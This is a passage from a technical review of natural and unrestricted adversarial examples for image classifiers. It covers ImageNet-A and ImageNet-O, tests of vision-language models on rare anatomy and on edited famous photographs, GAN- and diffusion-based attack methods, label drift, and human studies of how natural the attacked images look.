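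### Newer models on the same photographs

Filtering against ResNet-50 builds that network's weaknesses into ImageNet-A. Many other networks tested in 2019 and the years just after did not do much better, which suggests that the weaknesses are not peculiar to ResNet-50. A ResNet-50 retrained from scratch got 2.17% accuracy, and AlexNet, a much older network, got 1.77%. Hendrycks and colleagues trained a network further on 80% of ImageNet-A and saw no clear improvement on the rest. Changes in design helped more, and the best classifier in their experiments, a vision transformer called DeiT-base, reached 28.2%.

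By 2025 the best models had caught up with the human estimate. *Perception Encoder*, a model trained on 5.4 billion images paired with text, leads the results below. "Zero-shot" means the model matches each photograph to written class names without training on ImageNet's labels. In a "linear probe", researchers freeze the model and train only a simple final layer on ImageNet.

| Model | Test | Accuracy on ImageNet-A | Reported in |
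|---|---|---|---|
| Perception Encoder, largest version | Zero-shot | 92.6% | *Perception Encoder* (2025) |
| SigLIP 2 | Zero-shot | 90.5% | *Perception Encoder* |
| Perception Encoder, smallest version | Zero-shot | 62.4% | *Perception Encoder* |
| DINOv3 | Linear probe | 86.9% | *DINOv3* (2025) |
| Franca | Linear probe | 56.5% | *DINOv3* |

Because so many labels are wrong, small differences between the top scores mean little. A model that scores 92.6% may owe part of that score to matching wrong labels. The billions of web pictures used to train some models may also include some of these photographs, a risk that Li and colleagues raised in 2021.

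Not every recent model does well. Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues (2026) audited 22 vision-language models in *Beyond Standard Benchmarks*. SigLIP 2 was the most robust overall. Versions of CLIP that had undergone adversarial training, which teaches a model to resist small pixel changes, scored only 34.17% on ImageNet-A, lower than ordinary CLIP. Hendrycks and colleagues had seen the same effect on a smaller scale, when adversarial training lowered a ResNet-50's accuracy from 2.17% to 1.68%. Training a model to resist norm-bounded attacks evidently does not help it recognize unusual photographs and may make it worse at doing so.

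Whether a photograph is adversarial or out-of-distribution depends on the model. People presumably recognize these photographs as well as they did in 2019, but most are no longer adversarial for a model that classifies nine out of ten correctly, and they may no longer be out-of-distribution for one trained on much of the web. To find out whether today's best models have natural adversarial examples of their own, researchers would have to repeat the filtering against those models.

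### ImageNet-O and unknown classes

ImageNet-O tests for a different failure, in which a model confidently gives a familiar label to an object from a class it wasn't trained on. To build it, Hendrycks and colleagues removed the 1,000 standard ImageNet classes from ImageNet-22K, a larger collection gathered in the same way. They kept images that ResNet-50 still gave a standard label with high confidence, then selected 2,000 clear ones by hand. A *Tyrannosaurus* is a typical case, since the standard classes include triceratops but not *Tyrannosaurus*.

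None of the classifier's labels is right for such an image, so accuracy can't be used as a score. The classifier should have low confidence instead. Hendrycks and colleagues mixed the 2,000 images with ordinary ones, ranked them all by how unsure the classifier was, and measured how well this ranking placed the unknown classes above the ordinary images. Random ranking scores about 16.7% on their measure and perfect ranking scores 100%. ResNet-50 scored 16.2%, and DeiT-base 24.8%.

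ImageNet-O images fool the part of a system that is meant to detect unfamiliar things. They are out-of-distribution because of their class, but their style is close to that of the training images, and a person who knows the class, such as dinosaurs, can easily recognise them. They therefore support the view that out-of-distribution images need not look odd. However, the set has a labelling problem. Guo cites an inspection that found an object from a known class in 20% of the images, and a model's confident answer may have been correct in those cases.

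### Images that nobody designed

Hendrycks and colleagues quote a common definition of adversarial examples as inputs that an attacker has "intentionally designed" to cause a mistake. Nobody designed the dragonfly photographs for that purpose, but Hendrycks and colleagues argue that an attacker can choose real-world images instead of making them. Goodfellow's attacker does this by submitting one misclassified photograph repeatedly.

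Applied to unmodified photographs, "adversarial" describes how a picture reached the model. If a hiker's phone misidentifies a dragonfly, that is an ordinary error, but the same photograph could be used in an attack if someone searched 81,413 photographs for ones the model gets wrong and submitted those. *Towards Robustness of Neural Networks* (Basart, 2021), a dissertation by one of ImageNet-A's creators, also calls the images "hard-negative examples", which doesn't imply an attacker.

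Some unedited photographs show scenes that were arranged to mislead. The audit by Jia and colleagues includes 1,000 photographs of objects to which people had attached misleading labels, such as a sticker with the name of something else. A person sees an ordinary object with a sticker on it, but the robust versions of CLIP got 31.6% of the photographs right.

### Rare anatomy in medical images

ImageNet-A does not establish whether its individual photographs are improbable, but doctors have measured how rare some anatomical variations are. About one person in 500 has a horseshoe kidney, in which the two kidneys are fused at the bottom. About one in 10,000 has organs arranged as a mirror image of the usual pattern.

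Mayer, Kalinowski and colleagues (2025), in *6 Fingers, 1 Kidney*, paired 100 images of rare anatomy with 100 images of typical anatomy, including photographs, X-rays, ultrasound pictures and several kinds of scan. They chose images for the anatomy shown, without checking which ones made a model fail, so the results do not depend on filtering like ImageNet-A's. They asked three medical students and 25 vision-language models, which answer written questions about pictures, to do simple tasks such as counting fingers or saying which side the heart points to.

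| | Typical anatomy | Rare anatomy |
|---|---|---|
| Average of 25 models | 71% | 28% |
| GPT-5, the best model on rare anatomy | 79.9% | 43.9% |
| Average of three medical students | 91.2% | 83.0% |

The students' accuracy fell by about eight percentage points on rare anatomy, and the models' fell by 43. Many of the models' wrong answers described textbook anatomy. They reported two separate kidneys 96% of the time when shown fused kidneys, and answered "five" in 74% of cases when shown a hand with extra fingers. Size made little difference within one family of models, where accuracy on rare anatomy was 25.0% for the smallest version and 25.9% for one more than a hundred times larger.

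The errors come partly from a model's prior assumptions about the image. When Mayer and colleagues wrote prompts that wrongly suggested atypical anatomy, the pattern reversed and the models failed on typical images. A prompt that only mentioned the possibility of rare cases improved seven of eight models by 4 to 14 points, but a large gap remained.

This is better evidence than ImageNet-A that people can read individually rare images, but it has weaknesses. Some questions had very few images (four, for the rare version of the heart question), and the panel had only three students. The models date from 2025, and later ones may do better. Anatomy that is rare in the population may also not be rare in training data, because medical websites and textbooks collect unusual cases. The team removed markings that gave away an answer and shrank large images, so some pictures were modified, though the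 anatomy in them was not.

A realistic image can also have an unusual subject, such as rare anatomy. Most people would look twice at a real photograph of a six-fingered hand, and someone used to the mistakes of image generators might even take it for a fake.

### Familiar photographs with a false detail

Models gave the usual answer to the unusual medical images, and a similar tendency can cause errors on pictures that closely resemble famous ones. *Mandela-Bench* (Bao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) contains famous photographs, film stills and paintings edited so that the only sign of tampering is a false fact. One edit adds George Orwell, who died in 1950, to a picture of the 1986 World Cup final. The collection has 1,359 edits of this kind, 148 control edits that contradict no fact, and 474 untouched originals. Two programs that look for traces of editing did little better than chance.

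Bao and colleagues asked 36 models whether each picture was authentic and why. They gave credit only if the model called an edited picture fake and identified either what had been added, removed or replaced, or the fact that the edit contradicted. Even when prompted to check the people, objects and period against known facts, the best model, Gemini-3.8-Flash, earned credit on 55.1% of the edited pictures. GPT-5.6 came next with 36.0%. About a tenth of the edited pictures were controls, whose edits could not be detected from historical knowledge.

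In another 132 pictures, the researchers replaced a famous person's face with an artificial one. When asked who was in the picture, the worst-affected model still named the famous person in 72.7% of its answers. Failure to distinguish the faces was only part of the problem. When given the face alone, Kimi-K3 could tell the new face from the original in 55 of 119 cases, yet it judged the full photograph authentic in 63.6% of those 55 cases.

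Bao and colleagues cropped a separate group of edited pictures to remove the famous composition but keep the edit, then added a caption with the event and date. Twenty-one models usually recognised the scenes and caught at least a tenth of the edits in the full pictures. All 21 identified more of the edits in the cropped, captioned versions. Adding the same caption to the full pictures did not help. Recognising the scene seems to have led the models to answer from their memory of the original.

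The edited pictures may well look natural, but Bao and colleagues did not test them on people. That matters more here than for ImageNet-A, because viewers cannot tell the right answer from the picture alone. A person who does not recognise Orwell, or does not know when he died, has no reason to doubt a picture of him at a football match. If most viewers accept the picture as genuine, they make the same mistake as the model. The picture is then a successful forgery, but it is not an adversarial example under a definition that treats human judgement as the correct answer.

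## Adversarial images made by generating or editing pictures

Searching real photographs for adversarial images works only if a suitable photograph exists. An attacker who wants a photograph of a jellyfish that a particular network classifies as a broom could search a great many jellyfish photographs without finding one. Lin and colleagues give this as their reason for making such images instead of searching for them.

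The usual tool is a generator $g$, which turns a code $z$, and often a class $y$, into a picture. The attacker looks for a code that satisfies

$$\mathcal{O}(g(z,y))=y \quad\text{and}\quad f(g(z,y))\neq y,$$

so that people still see the class $y$ and the classifier $f$ does not. A computer can check the second condition by running the classifier on thousands of candidates. If the attacker knows the network's weights, it can also calculate which change to the code would increase the error fastest. The first condition depends on people, who cannot look at every candidate. Each method therefore uses some substitute for them during the search, such as a limit on how far the code may move, and much depends on how good the substitute is.

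### Small changes to a picture's code

The search in *Generating Natural Adversarial Examples*, by Zhao, Dua and Singh, keeps the new code close to that of an existing picture. The generator is part of a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one network produces pictures while another learns to tell them from real ones. A further network, the inverter $I$, turns an existing picture $x$ into a code. The search then looks for

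$$z^*=\arg\min_{z}\|z-I(x)\| \quad\text{with}\quad f(g(z))\neq f(x).$$

The basic version tries 5,000 random codes at a time, moving gradually outwards from $I(x)$. Because it needs only the classifier's predictions, it also works on models that have no gradients.

The resulting changes alter strokes instead of adding noise. Fading the vertical stroke of a handwritten 5 made LeNet, a small network with 98.71% accuracy, classify it as a 3. In a pilot study with 20 original digits and 13 responses to each question, people said that 71% of the images made against LeNet looked handwritten, compared with 88% of those made against a weaker classifier. In 78% of comparisons, people also found the changes more natural than those made by the fast gradient sign method.

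Participants in the pilot study judged whether the digits looked handwritten and which of two was closer to the original. They were not asked which digit they saw, and a 5 with a faded stroke could look perfectly handwritten but also look like a 3. The problem is clearer in the pictures of churches and towers. To change the classifier's answer from "church" to "tower", the search sharpened roofs, narrowed buildings or turned a tree into a tower. A person might well agree with the classifier that the result shows a tower.

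Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that they assume small changes to the code preserve a picture's class, and that large changes can make the picture look like it belongs to another class. They also found that fooling more accurate classifiers generally takes larger changes, so the assumption is less reliable for those classifiers.

### Images made from scratch

Song and colleagues did without an original picture and had people check the labels. They trained their generator together with an auxiliary classifier $c$, a second network that predicts a picture's class. To make an image of class $y_s$ that the classifier under attack labels $y_t$, an algorithm starts from a random code $z^0$ and adjusts $z$ to minimise $L_0+\lambda_1L_1+\lambda_2L_2$, where

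$$L_0=-\log f(y_t\mid g(z,y_s)),$$

$$L_1=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\max\{|z_i-z_i^0|-\varepsilon,\,0\},$$

$$L_2=-\log c(y_s\mid g(z,y_s)).$$

$L_0$ falls as the attacked classifier becomes more confident in the wrong label. $L_1$ is zero while each of the $m$ numbers in the code stays within $\varepsilon$ of its starting value, and grows once any of them moves further. Without $L_1$, searches from different starting points might all end at the same picture. $L_2$ falls as the auxiliary classifier becomes more confident in the intended class.

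The weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ balance the terms. For MNIST digits, Song and colleagues set $\lambda_2$ to zero, so the search did not use the auxiliary classifier. Only the class given to the generator and the closeness to the starting code kept the digit the same.

Five workers then labelled each image or answered "N/A". An attack counted as a success if the network gave the wrong label and most workers gave the intended one. All three networks in the table had undergone adversarial training.

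| Task | Accuracy on ordinary images | Success of norm-bounded attack | Success of generated images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 98.4% | 10.4% | 85.2% |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 96.3% | 59.9% | 84.2% |
| Faces, male or female (CelebA) | 97.3% | 20.5% | 91.1% |

The norm-bounded attack could change pixels only slightly but succeeded with any wrong answer, while the generated images had to produce a specific wrong answer. Despite these differences, resistance to small pixel changes clearly gave little protection against newly generated images.

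Song and colleagues also attacked two MNIST networks with mathematical guarantees that changes of up to 0.1 on the 0-to-1 brightness scale could fool one on at most 35.0% of digits and the other on at most 5.8%. For each network, they generated 1,000 images per digit that it misclassified. The workers gave the intended label to 86.6% of the images for the first network and 88.8% for the second. These results don't violate the guarantees, which cover only small changes to existing images.

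Most of the images were therefore legible, but they often did not pass as real. When workers saw a generated digit beside an ordinary one, they picked out the generated one 76.8% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. They picked out the altered digit 92.9% of the time when it came from a pixel attack with changes of up to 0.31, which was strong enough to succeed about as often as the generated digits. If workers were sure about some images and guessed on the rest, these rates would correspond to recognising about 54% of the generated digits and about 86% of the pixel-altered ones. On the other guaranteed network, the rates were closer, at 78.2% for generated digits and 87.6% for pixel-altered ones.

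Song and colleagues tested other networks on the MNIST images that people had confirmed. Those networks classified between 77.1% and 95.1% of the images correctly, which suggests that the digits were not badly malformed.

Song and colleagues say that their attack, like ordinary pixel attacks, exploits covariate shift. This description fits the images that workers gave the intended label. The other images may be unreadable or belong to another class, in which case the classifier's answer may not be a mistake.

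### Label drift

The human check mattered most for the digit 1. Workers labeled only 48.3% of the intended 1s made against one guaranteed network as 1s, and 57.3% of those made against the other, compared with more than 80% for every other digit. A search that rewards misclassification also rewards pictures that have really changed class, which this report calls label drift.

Simple filtering is enough to cause it. Suppose a generator produces a proper 1 in 98% of cases and a clear 7 in the other 2%, and a classifier gets 99% of both right. An attacker keeps every picture that the classifier does not label "1". As shares of all the pictures, the attacker keeps about

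$$0.98\times0.01=0.0098 \ \text{(misread 1s)}, \qquad 0.02\times0.99=0.0198 \ \text{(correctly read 7s)}.$$

Two-thirds of the supposed adversarial examples are then ordinary 7s. If the classifier's accuracy rises to 99.9%, that share rises to about 95%. A directed search can find more genuine errors than this kind of filtering, but it can also steadily make the image more like a real 7.

Song and colleagues argue that the error is usually the classifier's rather than the generator's. A generator turns a short code into many pixels, while a classifier reduces many pixels to a few scores. Given this difference and strong assumptions about the networks' weights, a small change to the code should disturb the classifier's output more than the generator's. Their results for the digit 1 show that this does not always hold.

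An auxiliary classifier can help when the search uses it, but it is also a neural network. Song and colleagues hoped its errors would be mostly unrelated to those of the classifier under attack. If both networks misclassify the same strange shape, $L_2$ may not stop the image from drifting. Human labels are more reliable, but they usually come after the search, so they can remove drifted images but not prevent them.

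### A distribution of pictures with the same meaning

Zhang, Zhang and Wischik, in *Constructing Semantics-Aware Adversarial Examples with a Probabilistic Perspective*, treat an attack as drawing a sample from the product of two distributions:

$$p_{\text{adv}}(x)\propto p_{\text{vic}}(x\mid y_t)\;p_{\text{dis}}(x\mid x_0).$$

The victim distribution $p_{\text{vic}}$ is high for images that the classifier gives the target label $y_t$. The distance distribution $p_{\text{dis}}$ is high for images that resemble the original, $x_0$. An image is likely under the product of the two only if it is reasonably likely under each. If resemblance is measured by the squared straight-line distance between pixel values, $p_{\text{dis}}$ is a bell curve centred on the original, and the method behaves like a traditional pixel attack.

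This formula also helps explain label drift. When the researchers sampled from the victim distribution alone, the samples for an ordinary MNIST network had only indistinct digit shapes, while those for an adversarially trained network were clear digits of the target class. Multiplying the adversarially trained network's distribution by a bell curve around the original image produced images with traces of both digits. The more a classifier relies on the shapes that people use, the more an attack has to make the image look like the target class to change the classifier's answer.

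To fix this, they replace the bell curve with a learned distribution of images that have the same meaning as the original. For each MNIST digit, they trained a generative model on shifted, rotated and warped copies. The label stays correct because the researchers chose transformations that preserve it. Allowing too much rotation, for example, could turn a 6 into a 9. Five annotators recognised the original digit in 92.6% of the resulting images. All the images fooled the attacked network, partly because the method discards failed attempts.

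One attack on ImageNet photographs briefly retrains a diffusion model on the single photograph under attack, so that it produces variations of that picture. Whether the original label still fits the edited picture depends on the model having learned which variations would change the label. Annotators saw each edited picture beside its original and were asked which one a computer had modified. They chose wrongly 25% to 31% of the time, depending on the strength of the attack, compared with 3% to 17% for four colour-editing attacks. The edits were harder to spot than recolouring, but annotators still identified the edited picture most of the time. The test did not measure whether people would give both pictures the same label.

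### Edits to colours, scenes and faces

Changing an image's colours leaves its shapes alone, which usually preserves the label, though a recoloured lemon can look like a lime. According to *AdvDiffuser* by Chen, Gao and colleagues, the ColorFool attack also keeps each region's lightness and allows some regions to change colour more than others.

Generators make it possible to edit other features. *Fine-Grained Synthesis of Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Poursaeed, Jiang and colleagues, 2019) uses StyleGAN, a generator with separate inputs for style and for random detail. In a generator of bedrooms, some style inputs control the camera's viewpoint, others the furniture, and others the colours and materials. The attack adjusts these inputs in small steps until the classifier gives a wrong answer. When any wrong answer will do, this usually takes two to ten steps. The attack doesn't explicitly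 check that the original label still fits the picture, but relies on the generator to keep the picture realistic and on stopping early to keep the scene the same.

For pictures of scenes, cats and cars, this worked very well. The majority of three workers gave the correct label to 98.7% of the images with style changes and 99.7% of those with changes to random detail. Other workers judged whether pictures were real or generated:

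| StyleGAN images | Judged real |
|---|---|
| Not attacked | 74.7% |
| Random detail changed | 74.3% |
| Style changed | 70.8% |

The attack therefore lowered apparent realism by at most about four percentage points. Most of the workers' remaining doubt applied to StyleGAN's pictures in general. The workers also saw real photographs, but Poursaeed and colleagues give no score for them, so it is unclear how close 74.7% is to the best possible result.

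Their edits to faces are less convincing. The classifier sorted faces into male and female, and the attack sometimes removed a man's beard or made a woman's face look more masculine. Such edits could also change how people sort the face. The labelling study covered only the scenes and objects, so it does not show whether people would still give the edited faces their original labels.

### Attacks with diffusion models

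An attacker can alter an image after any of a diffusion model's many denoising steps. *AdvDiffuser* does this after every step, changing the image slightly to push it towards misclassification. Each change is smaller than the noise the model is handling at that stage, so later steps can remove much of its visible effect.

When the attack starts from an existing photograph, a mask protects the main object. Chen and colleagues calculate which regions most support the correct label in the classifier under attack. They give each pixel a value $m$ between 0 and 1, with high values in those regions, and combine two images after every step:

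$$x_{t-1}=m\odot x_{t-1}^{\text{orig}}+(1-m)\odot x_{t-1}^{\text{attack}}.$$

The symbol $\odot$ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication, and $x_{t-1}^{\text{orig}}$ is the original photograph with a matching amount of noise. The important regions stay close to the original, while the background can change more.

Three adversarially trained ImageNet networks kept between 29% and 38% accuracy under norm-bounded attacks at 4/255, but less than 1% on AdvDiffuser's images. AdvDiffuser's mask comes from the classifier under attack, so if that classifier recognises stingrays by the water around them, the mask may protect the water instead of the stingray. Chen and colleagues assessed naturalness with automatic measures such as the Fréchet distance, which do not show what people would call the pictures.

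SD-NAE, the method of Lin and colleagues, changes the description of the picture instead. Stable Diffusion converts each word of a prompt into a list of numbers, called an embedding. For a prompt such as "A high-quality image of cat", the attack adjusts only the embedding of "cat" and keeps the random starting noise the same. A second term in the objective can penalise embeddings that move too far from that of the original word, but Lin and colleagues found they could often leave it out when they took few steps.

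The researchers made 200 attempts, 20 for each of ten classes, each starting from a picture the classifier labeled correctly. In 43.5% of the attempts, at least one image along the way still showed the intended class and fooled the classifier. Changing the starting noise succeeded only 10% of the time, and changing the embedding of the whole prompt succeeded 20% of the time.

The researchers judged the images themselves, knowing the intended class. They had also picked the ten classes for being easy to recognise, from 25 classes on which the classifier was at least 90% accurate. The result shows that the method can produce recognisable adversarial images, but it shows little about how often other people would agree with the labels, especially for harder classes.

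### Semantic-constrained examples

Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Exploring Semantic-constrained Adversarial Example with Instruction Uncertainty Reduction* that SD-NAE is prone to label drift because it optimises through the entire generation process. The attack can then fool the generator as well as the classifier, so the generator may no longer draw a cat even though the prompt still contains a modified version of "cat".

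Their recent method also starts from a written description, such as "Realistic image of boat, specifically, canoe". At each of many denoising steps, it roughly predicts the finished picture by taking one to four larger steps. It runs the classifier on that prediction and uses the result to adjust the current noisy image. It also generates a second picture from the same starting point without attacking it, and limits how far the attacked picture can differ from this one. The unattacked picture serves the same purpose as the original photograph in older attacks.

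Hu and colleagues also use the twin to score attacks. They count a success only if the classifier gets the twin right and the attacked picture wrong, and the success rate is the number of successes divided by the number of twins the classifier gets right. They then measure how similar the two pictures are. They chose to compare twins rather than have another model, such as CLIP, check the labels, because that model can also be wrong on unusual images, and the benchmark would then work only where the model is reliable.

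A stricter version of the test counts an attack as successful only if the classifier's answer falls outside a broader category, because confusing similar classes, such as a great white shark and a tiger shark, is hardly a serious failure. The table gives average success across six classifiers for images made against one of them, ResNet-50. Similarity to the twin is on a scale where 1 means identical.

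| Method | Success, exact label | Success, broader category | Similarity to twin, exact label |
|---|---|---|---|
| SD-NAE | 47.4% | 31.8% | 0.433 |
| Hu and colleagues | 62.0% | 47.9% | 0.961 |

Close similarity between an image and its twin is useful evidence that the label still fits, but not proof. A small change can matter a great deal, as the faded stroke in the 5 shows, and the classifier may have labelled the twin correctly by luck. Low similarity does not prove that the label no longer fits, because a lion in a different pose and against a different background is still a lion. A test based on twins therefore favours cautious edits over the varied covariate shifts that Lin and colleagues wanted.

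The method can also make three-dimensional objects, which Hu and colleagues filmed rotating. The attack succeeded on 92.2% of the objects whose unattacked versions the classifier got right. But the classifier got only 21.5% of the unattacked versions right, evidently because most of the renderings were too far from its training photographs or too poorly made.

### Training on generated images

Poursaeed and colleagues say that their images lie on the manifold of realistic images and that Song and colleagues' images lie further from it. Part of their evidence is a two-dimensional map of neural network features, on which their adversarial faces mix with real ones while Song and colleagues' faces are more separate. They also cite the effect of training a classifier on the images, arguing that if adversarial images follow the natural distribution, training on them should help with ordinary pictures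 instead of interfering.

The table shows accuracy on ordinary images. Poursaeed and colleagues ran the tests with Song and colleagues' method themselves.

| Adversarial images added in training | Ordinary training | With adversarial images |
|---|---|---|
| Poursaeed and colleagues, scenes | 88.9% | 89.5% |
| Poursaeed and colleagues, faces | 95.7% | 96.2% |
| Song and colleagues, handwritten digits | 99.5% | 98.2% |
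| Song and colleagues, house numbers | 97.8% | 96.4% |
| Song and colleagues, faces | 98.0% | 96.9% |
| AdvDiffuser, edited CIFAR-10 photographs | 94.7% | 81.8% |
| AdvDiffuser, CIFAR-10 images from scratch | 94.7% | 61.2% |

The results for AdvDiffuser do not fit this argument well. On faces, its images had a Fréchet distance of 8.4 from real ones, compared with 15.6 for Song and colleagues' method, so they were closer to the natural distribution by that measure. Yet training on AdvDiffuser's images reduced accuracy on ordinary pictures far more. The comparison is rough because the datasets and training procedures differed, but it suggests that accuracy after training is a poor test of whether images are natural.

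Label drift could also explain the losses. Workers rejected the intended label for about one in seven of Song and colleagues' MNIST images. A classifier trained on such images with their intended labels learns mistakes, however realistic the images look. Poursaeed and colleagues reduced this risk by training only on images that fooled the classifier within ten steps. Their gains of about half a percentage point might come partly from the extra training images. Training another classifier on unattacked StyleGAN images would help separate the effect of the attacks from that of the extra images.

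Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Unrestricted Adversarial Training without Compromise with Generalizability*, make the theoretical case that robustness and ordinary accuracy need not conflict. They define an unrestricted adversarial example as an image $x$ drawn from the natural distribution of its class that the classifier gets wrong:

$$x\sim P(x\mid y) \quad\text{and}\quad f(x)\neq y.$$

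They regard these images as slightly altered versions of natural pictures that are not in the dataset. Their system trains a generator, an attacker and the classifier together, along with a network that checks whether image-label pairs look genuine. They argue that if the generator matches the natural distribution exactly, the same classifier is optimal for both ordinary and adversarial images. They attribute the usual trade-off to the two kinds of image following separate distributions.

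This definition assumes that the images are on the natural distribution, so they are out-of-distribution only in the sense that the misclassified upside-down cats were. The theorem therefore cannot show whether the images that real generators produce are natural. It describes a perfect generator, and the further results for limited data bound the error instead of giving an exact match.

However, training on adversarial images may improve accuracy even if they come from a different distribution than the original images. Under covariate shift, a sufficiently flexible classifier with enough data could classify both sets correctly. Conflict between the sets is unavoidable only if their labels contradict each other, as they do after label drift, though in practice limited data and limited networks can also reduce accuracy. Poursaeed and colleagues cite one method, from "Adversarial Examples Improve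 Image Recognition", that trains on adversarial examples by giving them separate normalisation inside the network.

### Realistic images outside the classifier's classes

An attacker can avoid the problem of preserving a label by choosing a subject for which the classifier has no label. Hu and Pang (2025), in *Fooling machine learning models*, used generators trained on human faces and cartoon faces to attack classifiers of CIFAR-10 objects and traffic signs. For a target label $t$, such as "airplane", they search for

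$$z'=\arg\min_z \; L\big(f(g(z)),\,t\big),$$

where the loss $L$ is low when the classifier confidently answers $t$. Any answer about a face would be wrong, so Hu and Pang count only attacks that produce the label they chose in advance.

The attacks succeeded more than 97% of the time on average when the attacker knew the classifier's weights, and at least 62% of the time when the attacker could see only its outputs. The images also evaded three methods designed to detect out-of-distribution inputs. An attacker can use a ready-made generator for this and does not need the classifier's training data.

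In this attack, an image can be out-of-distribution without looking strange. A good face generator can produce a convincing face even though CIFAR-10 has no face class. The formula does not guarantee convincing faces, because it does not restrict $z$ to the codes that the generator normally receives. Lin and colleagues note that GANs can produce poor pictures when a search pushes their codes outside that range, so people still have to check whether the images look real.

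Most people could easily tell that a convincing face is not an airplane. Like ImageNet-O, the attack tests whether a system can recognise that an image belongs to none of its classes, whereas the generated digits and edited scenes test whether it can identify something it has learned.

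## How naturalness is measured with human judges

Researchers often call their attack images natural without testing the claim on people. *Towards Benchmarking and Assessing Visual Naturalness of Physical World Adversarial Attacks* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 48 papers on attacks that alter real objects, such as cars and road signs. Twenty described their attack as natural or stealthy, but 11 of those reported no experiment to support the description, and only five tested it on people, using very different methods.

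### Four questions

The method matters because judges can rank the same images differently depending on what they are asked. This could happen with three versions of the dog photograph: one in which an attacker repainted the wall green, one in greyscale, and one unedited but so dark that nobody can tell what the animal is.

People who are asked "What is this?" will name the dog in the first two versions but not in the dark one. If they are asked "How sure are you that somebody modified this?", they will probably suspect only the greyscale version. Viewers who see each edited version beside the original and have to pick the fake will also catch the green wall. Answers to "How realistic is this?" are harder to predict, since some people will rate the greyscale picture highly because it looks like an old photograph.

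Each question also needs its own baseline. When people choose between two pictures, random guessing would pick each one 50% of the time. Ratings have no fixed baseline, so researchers also have to collect ratings of real photographs for comparison.

*SSTA* (2023) describes an attack that shifts pixels instead of recolouring them. It was put to a test that is demanding for a small distortion, in which more than 20 people saw a clean image on the left and had 100 seconds to decide whether the image beside it was the same. People judged the second image unmodified in about 89% of more than 1,000 answers.

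### The SCOOTER experiment

SCOOTER, by Fazlija and colleagues, is the largest study of how natural unrestricted attacks look. It defines an unrestricted adversarial example as one that people rate about as highly as real images. The study tested six attacks with 346 participants. Three of the attacks, SemanticAdv, cAdv and NCF (Natural Color Fool), change colours. The other three, DiffAttack, AdvPP and ACA, use diffusion models. AdvPP is the attack by Zhang, Zhang and Wischik that samples from a product of two distributions.

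The attacks had to fool an adversarially trained ResNet-50, the most robust ResNet-50 on the RobustBench leaderboard at a limit of 4/255. The researchers chose it so that attackers could not succeed with faint pixel changes. For the originals, they picked 2,966 ImageNet photographs that each showed exactly one ImageNet object and that the network classified correctly with high confidence. They checked the photographs by hand and removed those with watermarks, filters, coloured borders or other signs of editing.

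About 600 people began the study online, but many did not reach the ratings. They first had to read five colour-vision plates correctly, including one with no digit. Many of those who failed had never chosen the option "I don't see a digit", so some were probably careless rather than colour-blind. Those who passed then read an explanation of common edits and had to find the edited picture in at least five of six pairs.

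Participants who passed rated 106 images one at a time, from −2 ("definitely modified") to +2 ("definitely real"). Fifty were real photographs and 50 came from a single attack. The other six were attention checks, three of them badly corrupted pictures and three with a written instruction saying which rating to choose. Anyone who failed two of the six was excluded. The program drew each person's images at random, so a participant did not normally see both an altered picture and its original.

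The instructions encouraged participants to be suspicious, telling them to count unusual colouring, greyscale and unusually sharp edges as modifications. The advertisement read, "How good are you at detecting modified images?", and participants moved up a leaderboard by rating images correctly. Someone scrolling through holiday photographs would be much less watchful.

### Why similarity needs its own test

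An attacker who wants to show that altered images look real needs evidence that people see no difference between them and real images. Most experiments look for a difference, for example between a drug and a placebo, so the usual statistical test assumes there is none and checks whether the data make that assumption implausible. Failing to find a difference this way is not enough, because a small or careless study will often miss one that exists.

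Suppose real images score 0.5 points higher than altered ones on average, and the standard error, which measures the uncertainty in that difference, is 0.3. The difference is $0.5/0.3\approx 1.7$ standard errors, short of the 1.96 that the usual significance test requires, but the true difference could easily be a whole point.

Fazlija and colleagues therefore used an equivalence test. It starts by assuming that the two averages differ by at least some margin, here 0.2 points, and asks whether the data rule that out in both directions. Write $\hat d$ for the measured difference and $s$ for its standard error. In a large study, the images pass at the usual 5% level if

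$$\frac{0.2-\hat d}{s}>1.645 \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{0.2+\hat d}{s}>1.645.$$

The example above fails, since $(0.2-0.5)/0.3=-1$. A measured difference of 0.12 with a standard error of 0.04 passes, with values of 2 and 8. The usual test would also find this difference significant, because it is three standard errors from zero. Both results can hold because the difference is real but too small to matter by the chosen standard.

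The researchers derived the margin from the first three experiments by drawing random groups of 50 participants, 50 million times per attack, and recording each group's average rating of the real photographs. In the most variable experiment, this average ranged from 0.75 to 1.11, a little less than 0.2 on either side of the middle. The margin therefore reflects how much these averages vary, not how large a difference would make a viewer suspicious in practice, which is arguably what an attacker cares about.

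### How the attacks did

All six attacks failed the test. The table lists them by the average rating of their altered images, highest first. The number of images for each attack depends on its success rate on the 2,966 photographs.

| Attack | Images that fooled the network | Average, altered | Average, real | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvPP | 241 (8%) | −0.52 | 0.59 | 1.11 |
| SemanticAdv | 422 (14%) | −1.06 | 0.92 | 1.98 |
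| ACA | 1,270 (43%) | −1.16 | 0.72 | 1.87 |
| DiffAttack | 1,341 (45%) | −1.39 | 1.00 | 2.39 |
| cAdv | 914 (31%) | −1.67 | 0.92 | 2.59 |
| NCF | 2,735 (92%) | −1.69 | 1.03 | 2.72 |

Failing an equivalence test does not prove that there is a difference, since a study with too few people would also fail. But here the gaps are five to fourteen times the margin, and no attack would have passed even with a margin of a whole point.

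In a seventh study, another 50 people rated the naturalness of images from an attack designed to transfer between networks. Only 108 of the attack's images fooled the robust ResNet-50. Those images had an average rating of −0.52, compared with 0.49 for the real photographs, so this attack also failed to produce natural-looking images.

The real photographs scored lowest in the studies of AdvPP, ACA and the transfer attack. They came from the same collection in every study, so their scores were probably lower because subtle fakes made people doubt real pictures too. Participants also took over eight seconds per image in the AdvPP and ACA studies, compared with six to seven in the other four. Because the real photographs' scores vary between studies, the gap between the ratings of real and altered images is a better basis for comparing attacks than the rating of the altered images alone. By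 that measure, ACA did slightly better than SemanticAdv.

Fazlija and colleagues conclude that success against the network does not go along with looking natural. Their figures suggest that more successful attacks actually tend to look less natural. AdvPP fooled the network least often and looked the most natural, NCF fooled it most often and looked the least natural, and the attacks between them roughly follow the same pattern. Six attacks are too few to establish a rule, but this trend would be expected if a robust network is fooled mainly by large, visible changes.

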